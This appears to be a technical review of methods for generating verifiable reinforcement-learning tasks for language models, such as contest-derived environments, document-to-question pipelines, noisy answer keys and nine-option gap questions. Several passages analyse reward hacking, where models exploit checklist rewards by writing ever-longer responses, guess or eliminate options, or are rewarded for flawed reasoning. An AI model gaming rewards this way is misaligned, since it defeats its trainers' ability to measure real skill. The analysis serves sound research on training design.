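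Counting environments also requires deciding when two of them are different. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an environment as new only if its tools or the rules for using them differ, so a new seed or new problem text is not enough. In its experiments, the same 10,240 tasks ran in different pools of environments, and the benefit of varied tasks depended on running them in varied environments.

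### Environments from programming contests

SCALER, by Xu and colleagues, starts from programming contest problems, which already come with a clear statement and correct solutions written by people. It runs those solutions to get its answer key, so the language model has less to get right and only has to write a program that generates new inputs.

The pipeline first keeps only problems that have exactly one correct output, which must be a number, a list or a piece of text. To test each new input generator, it runs several independent solutions on the generated inputs and checks that they all agree. Disagreement suggests that an input breaks the problem's rules or that more than one output is correct. The pipeline also generates many inputs of the same size and checks that the answers vary, because a model could otherwise earn rewards by repeating a common answer.

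Contest inputs can contain millions of numbers, so SCALER searches for the largest input size that fits in the model's prompt and that the solution can process within the time limit. It then divides the range of sizes, up to that maximum, into difficulty levels. From 4,973 suitable problems it produced 2,739 environments, nearly seven times as many as Zeng and colleagues wrote by hand. Xu and colleagues trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the SCALER environments and report better results than other reinforcement-learning methods across a range of reasoning benchmarks.

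### Combining two environments into a third

All of these methods add environments one at a time. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) join existing environments to make new ones. They treat an environment as a function *f* that gives exactly one output for each input. If another environment *g* accepts that kind of output as its input, then *g*(*f*(*x*)) is a new problem, and a computer can find its answer by running *f* and then *g*.

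Suppose *f* removes repeats from a list and sorts it, while *g* finds the largest difference between neighbouring numbers. For the list 7, 3, 9, 3, 14, *f* gives 3, 7, 9, 14. The differences are 4, 2 and 5, so *g* gives 5. Applying *g* to the original list would give 11, so the model can't skip the first step.

In the basic format, the model must report the result of every step. The reward is the number of correct results before the first mistake, divided by the number of steps. A model that gets the sorted list right and the final number wrong earns 1/2. A model that fails to remove the repeated 3 writes 3, 3, 7, 9, 14 and then 5. Its final answer is correct, but it earns 0 because its first step was wrong. Ordinary puzzle verifiers don't penalize such mistakes.

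Other formats use the same chains differently. In one, the model gets the starting value, the final value and a shuffled list of operations, and has to put the operations in order. If the start is 5, the end is 13 and the operations are "add 3" and "double", the model has to double first. A harder version mixes in operations that don't belong. Another format puts several unrelated problems in one prompt.

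With 300 environments there could be up to 89,700 ordered pairs, and far more chains of three or four. The real number is lower because each environment's output has to match the next one's input. Each step also needs a single answer, so a puzzle like Countdown, which has many correct expressions, can't be a step unless some rule picks one. The pipeline runs every chain and throws out those that crash, take too long or produce an intermediate result of 0 or 1. Chain length then sets the difficulty. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a two-step chain 81% of the time, but a twelve-step chain only 28%.

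Xiang and colleagues compared training on composed problems with training on the same environments separately. The scores are averages over benchmarks in programming, mathematics, logic puzzles, instruction following and long documents:

| Model and number of environments | Before training | Separate | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 300 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, 300 | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |
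| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 300 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 50 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Training on composed environments added 0.6 to 2.5 points over training on separate ones. For the smallest model, 50 composed environments did slightly better than 300 separate ones. Going from 50 to 300 separate environments added only 0.2 points, much less than the earlier results on the number of environments would suggest.

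Variety may not explain all of the gain, for two reasons. The runs used equal numbers of problems and training steps, but a composed problem can contain up to twelve smaller ones, so the model probably did more work per composed problem. The separate problems may also have been too easy, since the pool included only environments that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than 95% of the time. Chaining the problems made them harder as well as more varied, and the experiment had no group trained on separate problems of matching difficulty.

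In tests with the smallest model, making chains longer than two steps had little effect. Average scores for chains of two to six steps stayed between 50.7 and 51.2, with the best result at five, and differences this small could easily be noise.

### Work that a program cannot score

Every environment a team writes, generates or combines needs a program that can mark the answer. Zeng and colleagues leave creative writing and open-ended research to future work because no algorithm can define the reward. Difficulty is also hard to adjust in these domains. A longer list is harder to sort, but nobody has a similar way to make a short story harder to write well. ReSyn is also limited to tasks a program can check, since He and colleagues removed topics that didn't suit rule-based checking before they generated anything.

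Training tasks may not need to resemble the work they are meant to improve. Zeng and colleagues compare training in their environments to teaching a child long multiplication when a calculator would be faster. The exercise is supposed to build skills that are useful elsewhere. Their benchmark gains support this for mathematics, programming and logic, where answers can also be checked, but they did not test whether the skills transfer to writing.

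Another reply is that programs can score more kinds of work than puzzles suggest. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, start from a mathematical planning problem, such as how much stock a shop should order each week. A solver finds the best possible result before a language model turns the problem into a realistic scenario, with a database and tools. The agent has to look up information, place orders and live with the consequences. Its reward is

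$$r = \frac{u - u_0}{u^* - u_0}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where *u* is the agent's result, *u*₀ is the result of a simple default strategy and *u*\* is the best possible result. If the default earns $100, the best plan earns $200 and the agent earns $170, the reward is 0.7.

This kind of practice taught Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to solve planning problems step by step through tools, which written problems did not. Before training, the model scored 0.96 across five types of planning problem when it had the whole problem in writing, but only 0.20 when it had to use the tools. Training raised the tool-use score to 0.82. In a separate simulation of running an online shop for a year, training also raised the model's average closing balance over five runs from about 54,000 to 183,000.

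Shen and colleagues extended training on checkable tasks from single answers to long sequences of decisions. The reward still depends on quantities that a program can calculate, such as stock, costs and sales, so it can measure whether the shop made money but not whether a reply to an unhappy customer was tactful.

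## Turning documents into questions with short answers

A simulated shop needs a mathematical model, and most written knowledge has none. But encyclopedias, textbooks and web pages contain many facts that fit into a few words, and a language model can turn each of them into a question with an answer key. *Webscale-RL* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with the kinds of text used for pre-training. The model in training isn't given the document, so it has to answer from recall and reasoning.

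### One article through the pipeline

One of Cen and colleagues' examples is the Wikipedia article on Alterna Bank, a Canadian bank that serves most of its customers online or by phone. The article passes the pipeline's two initial filters. Simple rules first remove obviously poor documents, and then OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rejects pages that are mostly menus and footers, along with fragments that lack the context needed to check an answer.

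A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then picks a domain for the article and up to three personas, or kinds of reader who might be interested in it. Alterna's personas include a financial analyst and a commerce student. The domain determines which sample questions go into the next prompt, and the persona affects which facts the new question is about.

GPT-4.1 writes a question and a short answer from each persona's point of view, taking both entirely from the article, so it only has to find the answer in the text. For the analyst, it asks whether Alterna Bank is a member of the Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the answer is yes. For the student, it asks how customers' access to their accounts differs from that at most other direct banks. The answer is that they can access some accounts through branches.

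Finally, GPT-4.1-mini compares each pair with the article. It rejects the pair if the article doesn't support the answer or if the question gives the answer away. A question like "Which credit union owns Alterna Bank, a subsidiary of Alterna Savings?" should fail the second check. The team also removes questions that overlap with its test benchmarks.

The analyst's question shows that these checks are fairly loose. A model with no information about Alterna Bank could guess "yes" and would probably be right more than half the time, because people rarely write such questions about banks that aren't members. The student's question is better. A model could reason that direct banks usually have no branches, so an unusual one might have some.

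### Earlier collections

In *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) had already mined documents to produce 2.8 million questions with reference answers, in subjects from physics to economics. They used the questions to train smaller models on a stronger model's answers, and for self-training with rewards from reward models or the model's own judgement.

In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Nvidia's Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained against answer keys. Their 588,645 questions included about 193,000 new multiple-choice ones. A language model wrote some of these from textbook sections and others from a list of topics, with no source text. For the questions without a source text, DeepSeek-R1 answered each one several times and its most common answer became the key, so the key records only what one model usually answers.

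*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relied more on human authors. The team started with about 5 million entries from sites such as StackExchange and went back to the original pages for questions with human-written answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out about 1 million with short, checkable answers. The team removed the easier mathematics questions, had Gemini 2.0 Flash try each remaining question eight times, and dropped those it always or never solved, which left about 230,000. After training on them, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 62.8% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up from 51.6%.

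Ma and colleagues could use only pages where someone had already asked a question. Cen and colleagues' pipeline generates its own questions, so it can use any document that contains a suitable fact.

### The claim of 100 times fewer tokens

Cen and colleagues made roughly 1.2 million question-answer pairs from about a million documents, covering more than nine domains. About 550,000 pairs came from filtered web pages, 350,000 from Wikipedia, and the rest from mathematics and code collections. Lifestyle questions make up over 8.6% of the set and commerce questions over 3.3%, while most reinforcement-learning datasets have little on either topic.

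The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 150,000 of the pairs. For comparison, they continued pre-training the same model on the source documents, cleaning the text first in some runs. Every trained version also received 10,000 supervised examples, because the models with continued pre-training sometimes failed to start answering test questions.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | EvalPlus (code) | Average of 7 benchmarks |
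|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.8 | 47.6 | 57.3 | 47.6 |
| With continued pre-training | 39.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 | 48.3 |
| With continued pre-training on the best cleaned text | 39.9 | 44.4 | 57.6 | 48.7 |
| With Webscale-RL | 43.7 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 58.2 |

The headline claim is that this training can match continued pre-training with up to 100 times fewer tokens. This is based on a result on MMLU-Pro, where training on questions made from about 10 million tokens of text did as well as continued pre-training on 1 billion tokens.

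Those figures cover source text and leave out computation. With 16 rollouts per question, one pass through 150,000 questions produces 2.4 million responses. If they averaged 400 tokens, the model would have generated 960 million tokens, and a grading model would have had to mark every response. GPT-4.1 also used computation to write the questions. The result is therefore evidence that the method gets more out of a limited supply of text, but it doesn't show that the method uses less computation. It also comes from a single 3-billion-parameter model.

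The experiment both turned the documents into questions and replaced text prediction with rewards. No group trained on all 150,000 questions without rewards, so the separate effects of these changes are unknown. The largest gain in the table was about 10 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, although only about one in six of the training questions came from a mathematics collection. This suggests that the training also strengthened skills the model already had.

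### Blanking out names in a knowledge graph

*Knowledge-to-Verification* (K2V; Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different method for agriculture, law and medicine. A language model first extracts entities and the relations between them from a collection of text and links them into a knowledge graph. K2V then samples a chain of three entities joined by two relations and blanks out one entity at random.

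Suppose a medical text states that metformin treats type 2 diabetes and that type 2 diabetes can damage the kidneys. K2V blanks out the middle entity to make the question "Metformin treats ____, which can damage the kidneys." The answer is a name, so a program can check a response by comparing text. But if K2V blanked out "metformin" instead, insulin would also be correct, and the program would reject it. Using two relations narrows down the possible answers but does not guarantee that only one is correct.

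K2V also rewards the chain of thought. For each question, a language model writes a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, adapted from the marking guides for Advanced Placement courses in American high schools. A judge model checks the reasoning against each item. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + \mathbb{1}(\hat{y} = y)\cdot p$$

where *R*_format is at most 0.75, *R*_answer is 6 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the share of checklist items that the reasoning meets. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the model's answer ŷ matches the key *y* and 0 if it doesn't. A well-formatted correct answer that meets four of five items earns 0.75 + 6 + 0.8 = 7.55. A wrong answer earns at most 0.75, however good its reasoning looks. Because *p* can vary, even a group of correct rollouts can teach the model something.

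Yuan and colleagues built training sets from 20 to 40 megabytes of text per field and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. The table gives average accuracy on exam-style benchmarks. Synthetic Data RL, an earlier method of generating questions, was the strongest of four rivals that the team trained on the same text:

| Model | Agriculture | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.1 | 66.3 | 79.0 |
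| Synthetic Data RL | 74.9 | 65.5 | 79.5 |
| K2V | 78.1 | 68.5 | 83.0 |

Synthetic Data RL is a fairer baseline for K2V than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no training on the specialist text. K2V led Synthetic Data RL by about 3 points in each field.

Tests with a 3-billion-parameter model show how much each part of the K2V reward contributed. The model scored 78.5% on a Chinese medical licensing exam when trained with the full reward. Without the checklist it scored 75.9%, so most of the benefit came from the answer key. When wrong answers could also earn checklist points, the score fell to 72.2%. With the checklist alone, it fell to 66.9%. In that last run, longer responses met more checklist items, and the model wrote longer and longer ones until the computer ran out of memory.

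Building the data took about 282 hours on an Nvidia H100 with a 72-billion-parameter generator. A model trained on questions from a 7-billion-parameter generator did nearly as well, scoring 76.7% on the same exam. The choice of model to train mattered much more than the choice of generator. K2V worked on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged 62.9% in medicine, but the base version fell to 22.7%.

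### Marking a free-text answer

Comparing text works for K2V because the answers are names. Akter and colleagues also used string rules, so they kept open-ended questions only if the answer was ten words or shorter. Such rules can still misjudge short answers. For a question in Ma and colleagues' set about the work needed to push a box, the reference answer is 4.9 J. The rule-based verifier rejected a response of 4.9 N·m, which is also correct because a joule is a newton-metre.

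Ma and colleagues therefore trained a grading model with 1.5 billion parameters on verdicts from Gemini 2.0. The grader receives the question, the answer key and the short answer being graded, then writes its reasoning and a verdict of true or false. A correct answer loses up to 0.5 of its reward if its length differs from the key's, which discourages padding.

Grading models also make mistakes. In *VerifyBench* (2025), one of the best specialised graders judged 96.2% of chemistry answers correctly, 94.0% of physics answers and 90.0% of biology answers. Newer models can do better on narrower tasks. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) had GPT-5 decide whether mathematics answers were equivalent and found no errors in a final sample of 100, which puts the true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

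*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a condition for when training can survive such errors:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

TPR is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and FPR is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.7. Correct answers still receive more reward on average, so training favours them. If *J* is negative, training makes the model worse. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors showed the same turning point at zero.

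These average rates don't account for reward hacking. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists this among the drawbacks of grading models, along with the memory a second model takes up. The paper instead proposes rewarding the model being trained for making the reference answer more probable, which needs no grader.

### What the key certifies

Even a perfect grader could only establish that a response agrees with the answer key, and the key only records what the document states. Cen and colleagues' correctness check uses the same document, so it can catch a mistake by GPT-4.1 but not one by the article's author. Facts can also go out of date. If Alterna Bank closed its branches, the commerce student's question would still reward the old answer.

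The answer key also treats contested claims as settled. If a textbook attributes a recession to high interest rates, the pipeline can generate a question about the cause and store "high interest rates" as the only correct answer. A model that gives a different, well-supported explanation gets no reward. The pipeline might also generate the same question from another textbook with a conflicting answer, and the model would then get contradictory rewards.

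Cen and colleagues give no error rate for their keys. Human-written keys can be very unreliable too. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions about databases whose answers are queries in the database language SQL. They had to correct 372 of them, or 62%.

### Why the share of wrong keys grows

The share of questions with wrong answer keys can grow during training, because trainers drop the questions that a model always gets right. Suppose 500 of 10,000 questions, or 5%, have wrong keys. If the model always solves 60% of the 9,500 sound questions, the trainer drops those 5,700. This leaves 3,800 sound questions and 500 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises to about 12%. Once the model always solves 90% of the sound questions, only 950 remain and the faulty share is about 34%.

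Dropping questions that the model always fails, by contrast, lowers the share of faulty questions. If a key contains a random misprint, no rollout is likely to match it, and the trainer will discard the question. Suppose 400 of the 500 faulty questions are like this. After the first round of dropping, the set would contain 3,800 sound questions and 100 faulty ones, a faulty share of 2.6%. However, this filter also removes sound questions that the model always fails because they are too hard.

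The 100 faulty questions that survive are the more harmful kind. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong answer key "active" if the model can produce that answer and "inactive" if it can't. An inactive key wastes computation, while an active one rewards the model for a mistake. A key that repeats a common misconception is likely to be active, because the model probably saw the misconception during pre-training.

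### Experiments with wrong keys

Some early evidence that wrong answer keys hardly matter came from data in which some of the supposedly wrong keys were right. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. A full recheck removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

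Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. It scored 8.5% to 10% lower than the same model trained on correct keys, and no higher than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. When only 10% of the keys were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5%. This was a severe test because the wrong keys were the model's own earlier mistakes, which it could easily repeat.

Zhu and Kang found that real errors also reduced accuracy. They trained five larger models on the 600 BIRD examples, once with the original keys and once with the corrected ones. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original keys. Few collections are likely to have as many errors as this one, so the result is weak evidence about a set with 5% wrong keys.

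Methods that repair the damage offer more hopeful evidence. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the answer keys with text the model would almost never produce. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training raised the average to 44.5% with 10% of the keys replaced and to 36.1% with half replaced.

Their repair method tracks the model's most common answer to each problem. If that answer is becoming more frequent and has also been the most common over training as a whole, it replaces the key. With half the keys replaced, the repair raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9%. It also helped with active wrong keys by an average of 3.9 points across different error rates.

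This repair assumes that the model is already more likely to produce the right answer than the wrong key. That is plausible in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer. For an obscure fact from a legal or medical document, the model's most common answer may be a popular mistake, and the method could then replace a correct key with a wrong one.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust rewards using estimates of how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. They report that this improves reasoning with both artificial and real verifier errors. Zhu and Kang tested one of these corrections on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys and found no consistent benefit, even though they supplied it with the true error rates.

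The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. If a grader makes mistakes at random, correct answers to a question still earn more on average than wrong ones, but if the answer key is wrong, the correct answer to that question earns nothing every time. An overall error rate doesn't show which questions have wrong keys, so for documents, checking the keys is probably more useful than adjusting the rewards.

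### What never becomes a question

These methods would use only part of what documents contain even if every answer key were right. Cen and colleagues ask for answers such as a number, date, name or short phrase, and K2V's answers can only be entity names. Ma and colleagues kept less than 5% of their original 5 million entries, although they removed many for other reasons.

A court judgment could produce questions about the date, the statute and the damages. The judge may have spent ten pages weighing two precedents, and one question could be which precedent prevailed, but the answer key would contain only the outcome, not the argument. Similarly, a review of a novel could produce questions about the author's name and the year of publication, but not about whether the review is fair or why it is enjoyable to read.

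Covering more subjects doesn't solve this. Cen and colleagues show that their questions cover a wider range of topics than those in another large training set, but answering a commerce question about which services a bank offers is still very different from advising a customer. The benchmarks have the same bias. They are mostly multiple-choice exams, mathematics and code, so they don't measure whether a model has improved at argument, judgement or style.

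K2V's checklists make the reward depend partly on the reasoning, but only for questions whose correct answer is a name. Lu and colleagues remove text from a document and ask the model to choose the missing text from several options. The answer doesn't have to be short, so the missing text can be a whole step of an argument.

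## Hiding part of a passage and asking which option fits

Golden Goose, which Lu and colleagues at Nvidia published in January 2026, makes a multiple-choice question out of a gap in a passage. OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the questions and a smaller model trains on them:

1. GPT-5 reads a source text and picks several consecutive sentences, equations or lines of code that contain important reasoning.
2. It cuts them out and leaves a marker in the gap. The removed text becomes the correct option.
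3. It writes at least ten distractors, which are wrong but plausible options. The prompt asks for text that resembles the removed part in style and length but is incorrect.
4. The trainer shuffles the options and gives each a letter. Lu and colleagues settled on nine options per question.
5. The model in training reads the passage and the options, reasons, and chooses a letter. The verifier compares that letter with the answer key.

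In symbols, a question is

$$Q = (S_{\text{mask}},\ \{t\} \cup D)$$

where *S*_mask is the passage with the gap, *t* is the removed text and *D* is the set of distractors. Comparing letters avoids the mistakes that string rules and grading models make with free-text answers, and it needs no second model during training.

### The missing equation

The textbook question about ammonia and copper sulfate shows the method at work. The book's solution explains that ammonia acts as a weak base and generates hydroxide ions (OH⁻), and then gives three equations. GPT-5 removes the first and leaves the other two:

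- Cu²⁺ + 2OH⁻ → Cu(OH)₂
- Cu(OH)₂ + 4NH₃ → [Cu(NH₃)₄]²⁺ + 2OH⁻

These equations account for the precipitate and for the dark blue solution. The paper prints four of the options for the gap:

- A: NH₃ + OH⁻ ⇌ NH₂⁻ + H₂O
- B: NH₃ → NH₄⁺ + e⁻
- C: NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + OH⁻
- G: NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + O²⁻

The answer is C. Ammonia takes a hydrogen ion from water and leaves hydroxide, which the reaction in the next equation uses up. A model that can work this out could write the equation without the options.

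A model could also find C using very little chemistry. Option B has three hydrogen atoms on the left and four on the right, and option G has five and four, so counting atoms rules out both. Option A balances, but it consumes hydroxide, whereas ammonia generates hydroxide according to the sentence before the gap. The question therefore tests careful reading and arithmetic as much as knowledge of how bases behave.

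### Four kinds of text that had no usable check

Lu and colleagues chose sources that builders of RLVR datasets had mostly left out. Nvidia's model card for *GooseReason-4B-Instruct*, the model trained on the results, lists the number of tasks from the first three:

| Source | Tasks | Why a program could not check it |
|---|---|---|
| AoPS-Instruct: about 600,000 questions and answers from a mathematics forum | 235,836 | Many answers are whole proofs, and some are incomplete |
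| MegaScience: 650,000 questions and answers from nearly 12,000 university textbooks | 155,496 | Answers contain specialised formulas or run to several paragraphs |
| rStar-Coder: synthetic programming problems | 281,793 | This part of the collection has no test cases |
| Web pages about cybersecurity | about 180,000 | The pages contain no questions |

The first three sources make up a training set called GooseReason-0.7M. Lu and colleagues say it has over 0.7 million tasks, but the figures on the model card add up to about 673,000.

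The web pages needed more preparation, so GPT-5 first extracted or summarised a passage of 100 to 600 words from each page, or returned nothing if the page had no educational value. Some of the gaps were easy to fill from context, so the team removed questions that the model in training answered correctly in all 16 rollouts. They used the mathematics, science and programming questions as GPT-5 wrote them.

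The answer key correctly records which text GPT-5 removed, but that text can be wrong. The programming solutions came from another language model and had no tests, so a removed line might contain a bug, and training would then reward choosing the buggy line.

GPT-5 can also miscopy a passage while rewriting it with a gap. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026), which reuses the nine-option format with an open model, guards against this by having the model output only the span to remove. A program then searches the passage for that span and cuts it out, or rejects the question if it finds no match.

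### Why Lu and colleagues chose nine options

The team compared question formats on the mathematics tasks by sampling 16 rollouts per question from the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model that had used up most of its original training problems.

In the open-ended version, the model had to write the missing text and a language model judged it. On more than 83% of the questions, every rollout failed. Lu and colleagues attribute this largely to poor instruction following, because the model tended to solve the whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap. So the failures reflect this model's behavior as well as the format, and other methods do train models to write a missing segment for a second model to grade.

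With three options, most questions were too easy because the model could eliminate the wrong options by looking for flaws, without working out what belonged in the gap. With nine options, elimination used more of the model's limited output length, and over 70% of the questions were effective examples, meaning the model answered them correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

However, a model that guesses at random among nine options would do better on this measure. The chance that a group of 16 guesses contains both outcomes is

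$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{16} - \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{16} \approx 0.85$$

The same formula gives the share of mixed groups for other ways of answering:

| How the model answers | Chance of being right | Mixed groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all nine options | 11% | 85% |
| Eliminates six and guesses among three | 33% | 99.8% |
| Eliminates seven and guesses between two | 50% | over 99.9% |
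| Reasons correctly 95% of the time | 95% | 56% |

A model that guesses produces more mixed groups than one that usually reasons to the answer. The 70% figure shows that the questions give GRPO a training signal, but it is not evidence that they train reasoning. Average accuracy would be more informative, since guessing yields only 11% on average. Testing the model on the options without the passage would be better still, because any score well above 11% would mean that the options themselves reveal the answer.

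Elimination is a bigger problem in training than guessing. Lucky guesses, like random verifier errors, share little that the model can learn, but elimination works on many questions, so training can strengthen it.

### Weak distractors and rewarded mistakes

Several laboratories had already become wary of multiple-choice training. According to Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 discarded such questions or rewrote them without options. Guo and colleagues kept the options and studied how their number and quality affect training. They model the chance that flawed reasoning still leads to the right option as

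$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and *s* is the model's tendency to prefer the right option for other reasons, such as the weakness of its rivals.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and *s* is 0.4. With four options, the chance is 0.2 + 0.125, or about 33%. Nine options reduce it to about 26%, and adding more can't bring it below 20%. If better distractors lower *s* to 0.1, the chance with four options is about 18%.

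To test this, Guo and colleagues trained two models on versions of the MMLU-Pro exam. They measured a distractor's strength by how often a model's wrong answers landed on it. The table shows accuracy on ten-option questions after training, with each model's own mistakes determining which distractors were weak or strong for it:

| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and its weakest distractor | 49.4 | 39.9 |
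| Correct answer and a random distractor | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| Correct answer and its strongest distractor | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| All ten options | 58.6 | 50.1 |

Weak distractors clearly did harm. Models trained on them soon answered many questions correctly every time, and their responses became shorter. But using the strongest distractor instead of a random one helped by less than a point, so the evidence for avoiding weak distractors is better than the evidence for seeking out the strongest.

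Guo and colleagues conclude that the number of options matters less than people think, although using all ten gave the best scores in the table. They attribute much of that advantage to format, because models did best when training and test questions had the same number of options.

They also checked the reasoning in sampled responses, first with a language model and then with human reviewers. Some responses earned a reward through flawed reasoning, which teaches the model to repeat it. Moving from two options to ten cut the share of such responses from 24.1% to 9.5%.

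Over seven rounds, their remedy replaces the distractors that the model in training seldom picks. Qwen2-7B averaged 42.6% on five medical benchmarks after training on the revised questions, up from 40.9% after training on the originals. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.9%, up from 49.5%. The paper's headline gains of more than 3 points are relative to untrained models.

### Distractors that are also correct

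A generator meant to write very plausible wrong answers sometimes writes a right one. Guo and colleagues found this in 222 of 5,000 medical questions. In one, the correct answer was vitamin B1 and the new distractor was thiamine, another name for it. Their pipeline checks for such pairs and replaces the distractor.

One of the programming examples printed in Lu and colleagues' paper has a similar problem. A C program needs memory for a grid of five rows with five integers each, and the missing line reserves the memory for one row. The correct option multiplies the size of an integer by five. Option H multiplies the size of a pointer (a memory address) by five. On an ordinary 64-bit computer, a pointer takes eight bytes and an integer takes four, so option H reserves 40 bytes instead of 20. This wastes memory, but the program still runs correctly. Option H would pass a test case, but it earns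 no reward because it doesn't match the answer key.

A distractor's wording can also reveal that it is wrong. In the paper's cybersecurity example, the removed sentence says that an attacker can stop a victim from creating a file whose name is known in advance. In one distractor, directory operations "always" degrade, and in another, the attacker can block any file, even in private directories. A model could learn to avoid options with sweeping claims without learning anything about file systems.

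Style is another possible clue, because people wrote many of the removed passages and GPT-5 wrote the distractors. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) examines this clue in the Golden Goose construction. It first tests whether statistical measures from machine-text detection can separate the real option from the generated ones, and then whether models learn to exploit the difference during training. The paper tests these separately because a model may not learn to use a clue that a detector can find.

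### Restarting a model that had stopped improving

Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved for about 300 steps on the ProRL data, the mix of checkable tasks that Nvidia had used for its 1.5-billion-parameter model, and then stalled. Lu and colleagues continued the training in two separate runs, one on the same data and one on a mix of 55% ProRL and 45% GooseReason data.

| Training | Mathematics (6 tests) | Programming (6 tests) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
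|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.21 | 42.63 | 60.26 |
| 333 steps on the ProRL data | 71.65 | 53.46 | 64.39 |
| 156 more steps on the ProRL data | 70.36 | 53.89 | 62.87 |
| 270 more steps with GooseReason added | 73.83 | 55.70 | 66.79 |

Adding GooseReason raised all three scores by just over 2 points, while more of the old data lowered two of them. The ProRL-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model also resumed improving when the team added GooseReason.

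The mathematics and programming results are the best evidence that the training does more than teach test technique, because on those tests the model must produce an answer or a working program. GPQA Diamond is weaker evidence because it is itself multiple choice. The paper's headline gain of 2.27 points averages the gains in the three columns, so this one science test counts as much as the six mathematics tests combined.

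The mathematics gain is concentrated too, with more than three quarters of it coming from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems each. Scores on the other four tests rose by 0.3 to 1.4 points.

The run with GooseReason also lasted 114 steps longer than the run it was compared with. A separate experiment avoids this problem by training fresh copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 200 steps each. The copy trained on both GooseReason and the ProRL data scored higher at the same number of steps. Neither experiment compares GooseReason with an equal number of new problems in the usual formats, so some of the benefit may come from having new problems of any kind.

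### The cybersecurity result

For cybersecurity, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for only 100 steps on the questions made from web pages. Its average over three benchmarks rose from 74.55 to 78.99:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-MCQ | 63.44 | 73.79 | 10.35 |
| CyberMetric | 89.78 | 92.05 | 2.27 |
| SecEval | 70.44 | 71.14 | 0.70 |

All three benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the model practised the format of the tests as well as their subject, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. A useful control would be to train another copy of the model on gap questions about an unrelated subject and give it the same cybersecurity tests.

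The uneven gains suggest that the model learned more than a general skill at eliminating options. That skill should also have helped on SecEval, but the score there barely moved, even though the model was still getting almost 30% of the questions wrong. Nearly all the improvement came on CTI-MCQ, which covers threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). The model may have learned relevant facts from the source pages, which included threat reports and material from MITRE, an organisation that catalogues attack techniques. None of the three benchmarks has the model investigate an attack or repair a system, so the results only show how well it answers questions about security.

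Lu and colleagues also emphasise that their model beat Llama-Primus, a larger model specialised in cybersecurity. The best version of Llama-Primus averaged 67.93, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct already scored more than 6 points higher before this training.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

A model can be better at recognising a correct answer than at producing it. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) removed the options from mathematics and engineering questions whose answers are expressions such as equations or matrices. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 62.9% for OpenAI's o3 and from 69.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-235B. On one problem, Qwen3-235B had worked backwards from the options to the right answer, but without them it made a false assumption and got the answer wrong. Some drop is natural, because producing an expression is harder than picking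 one from a list.

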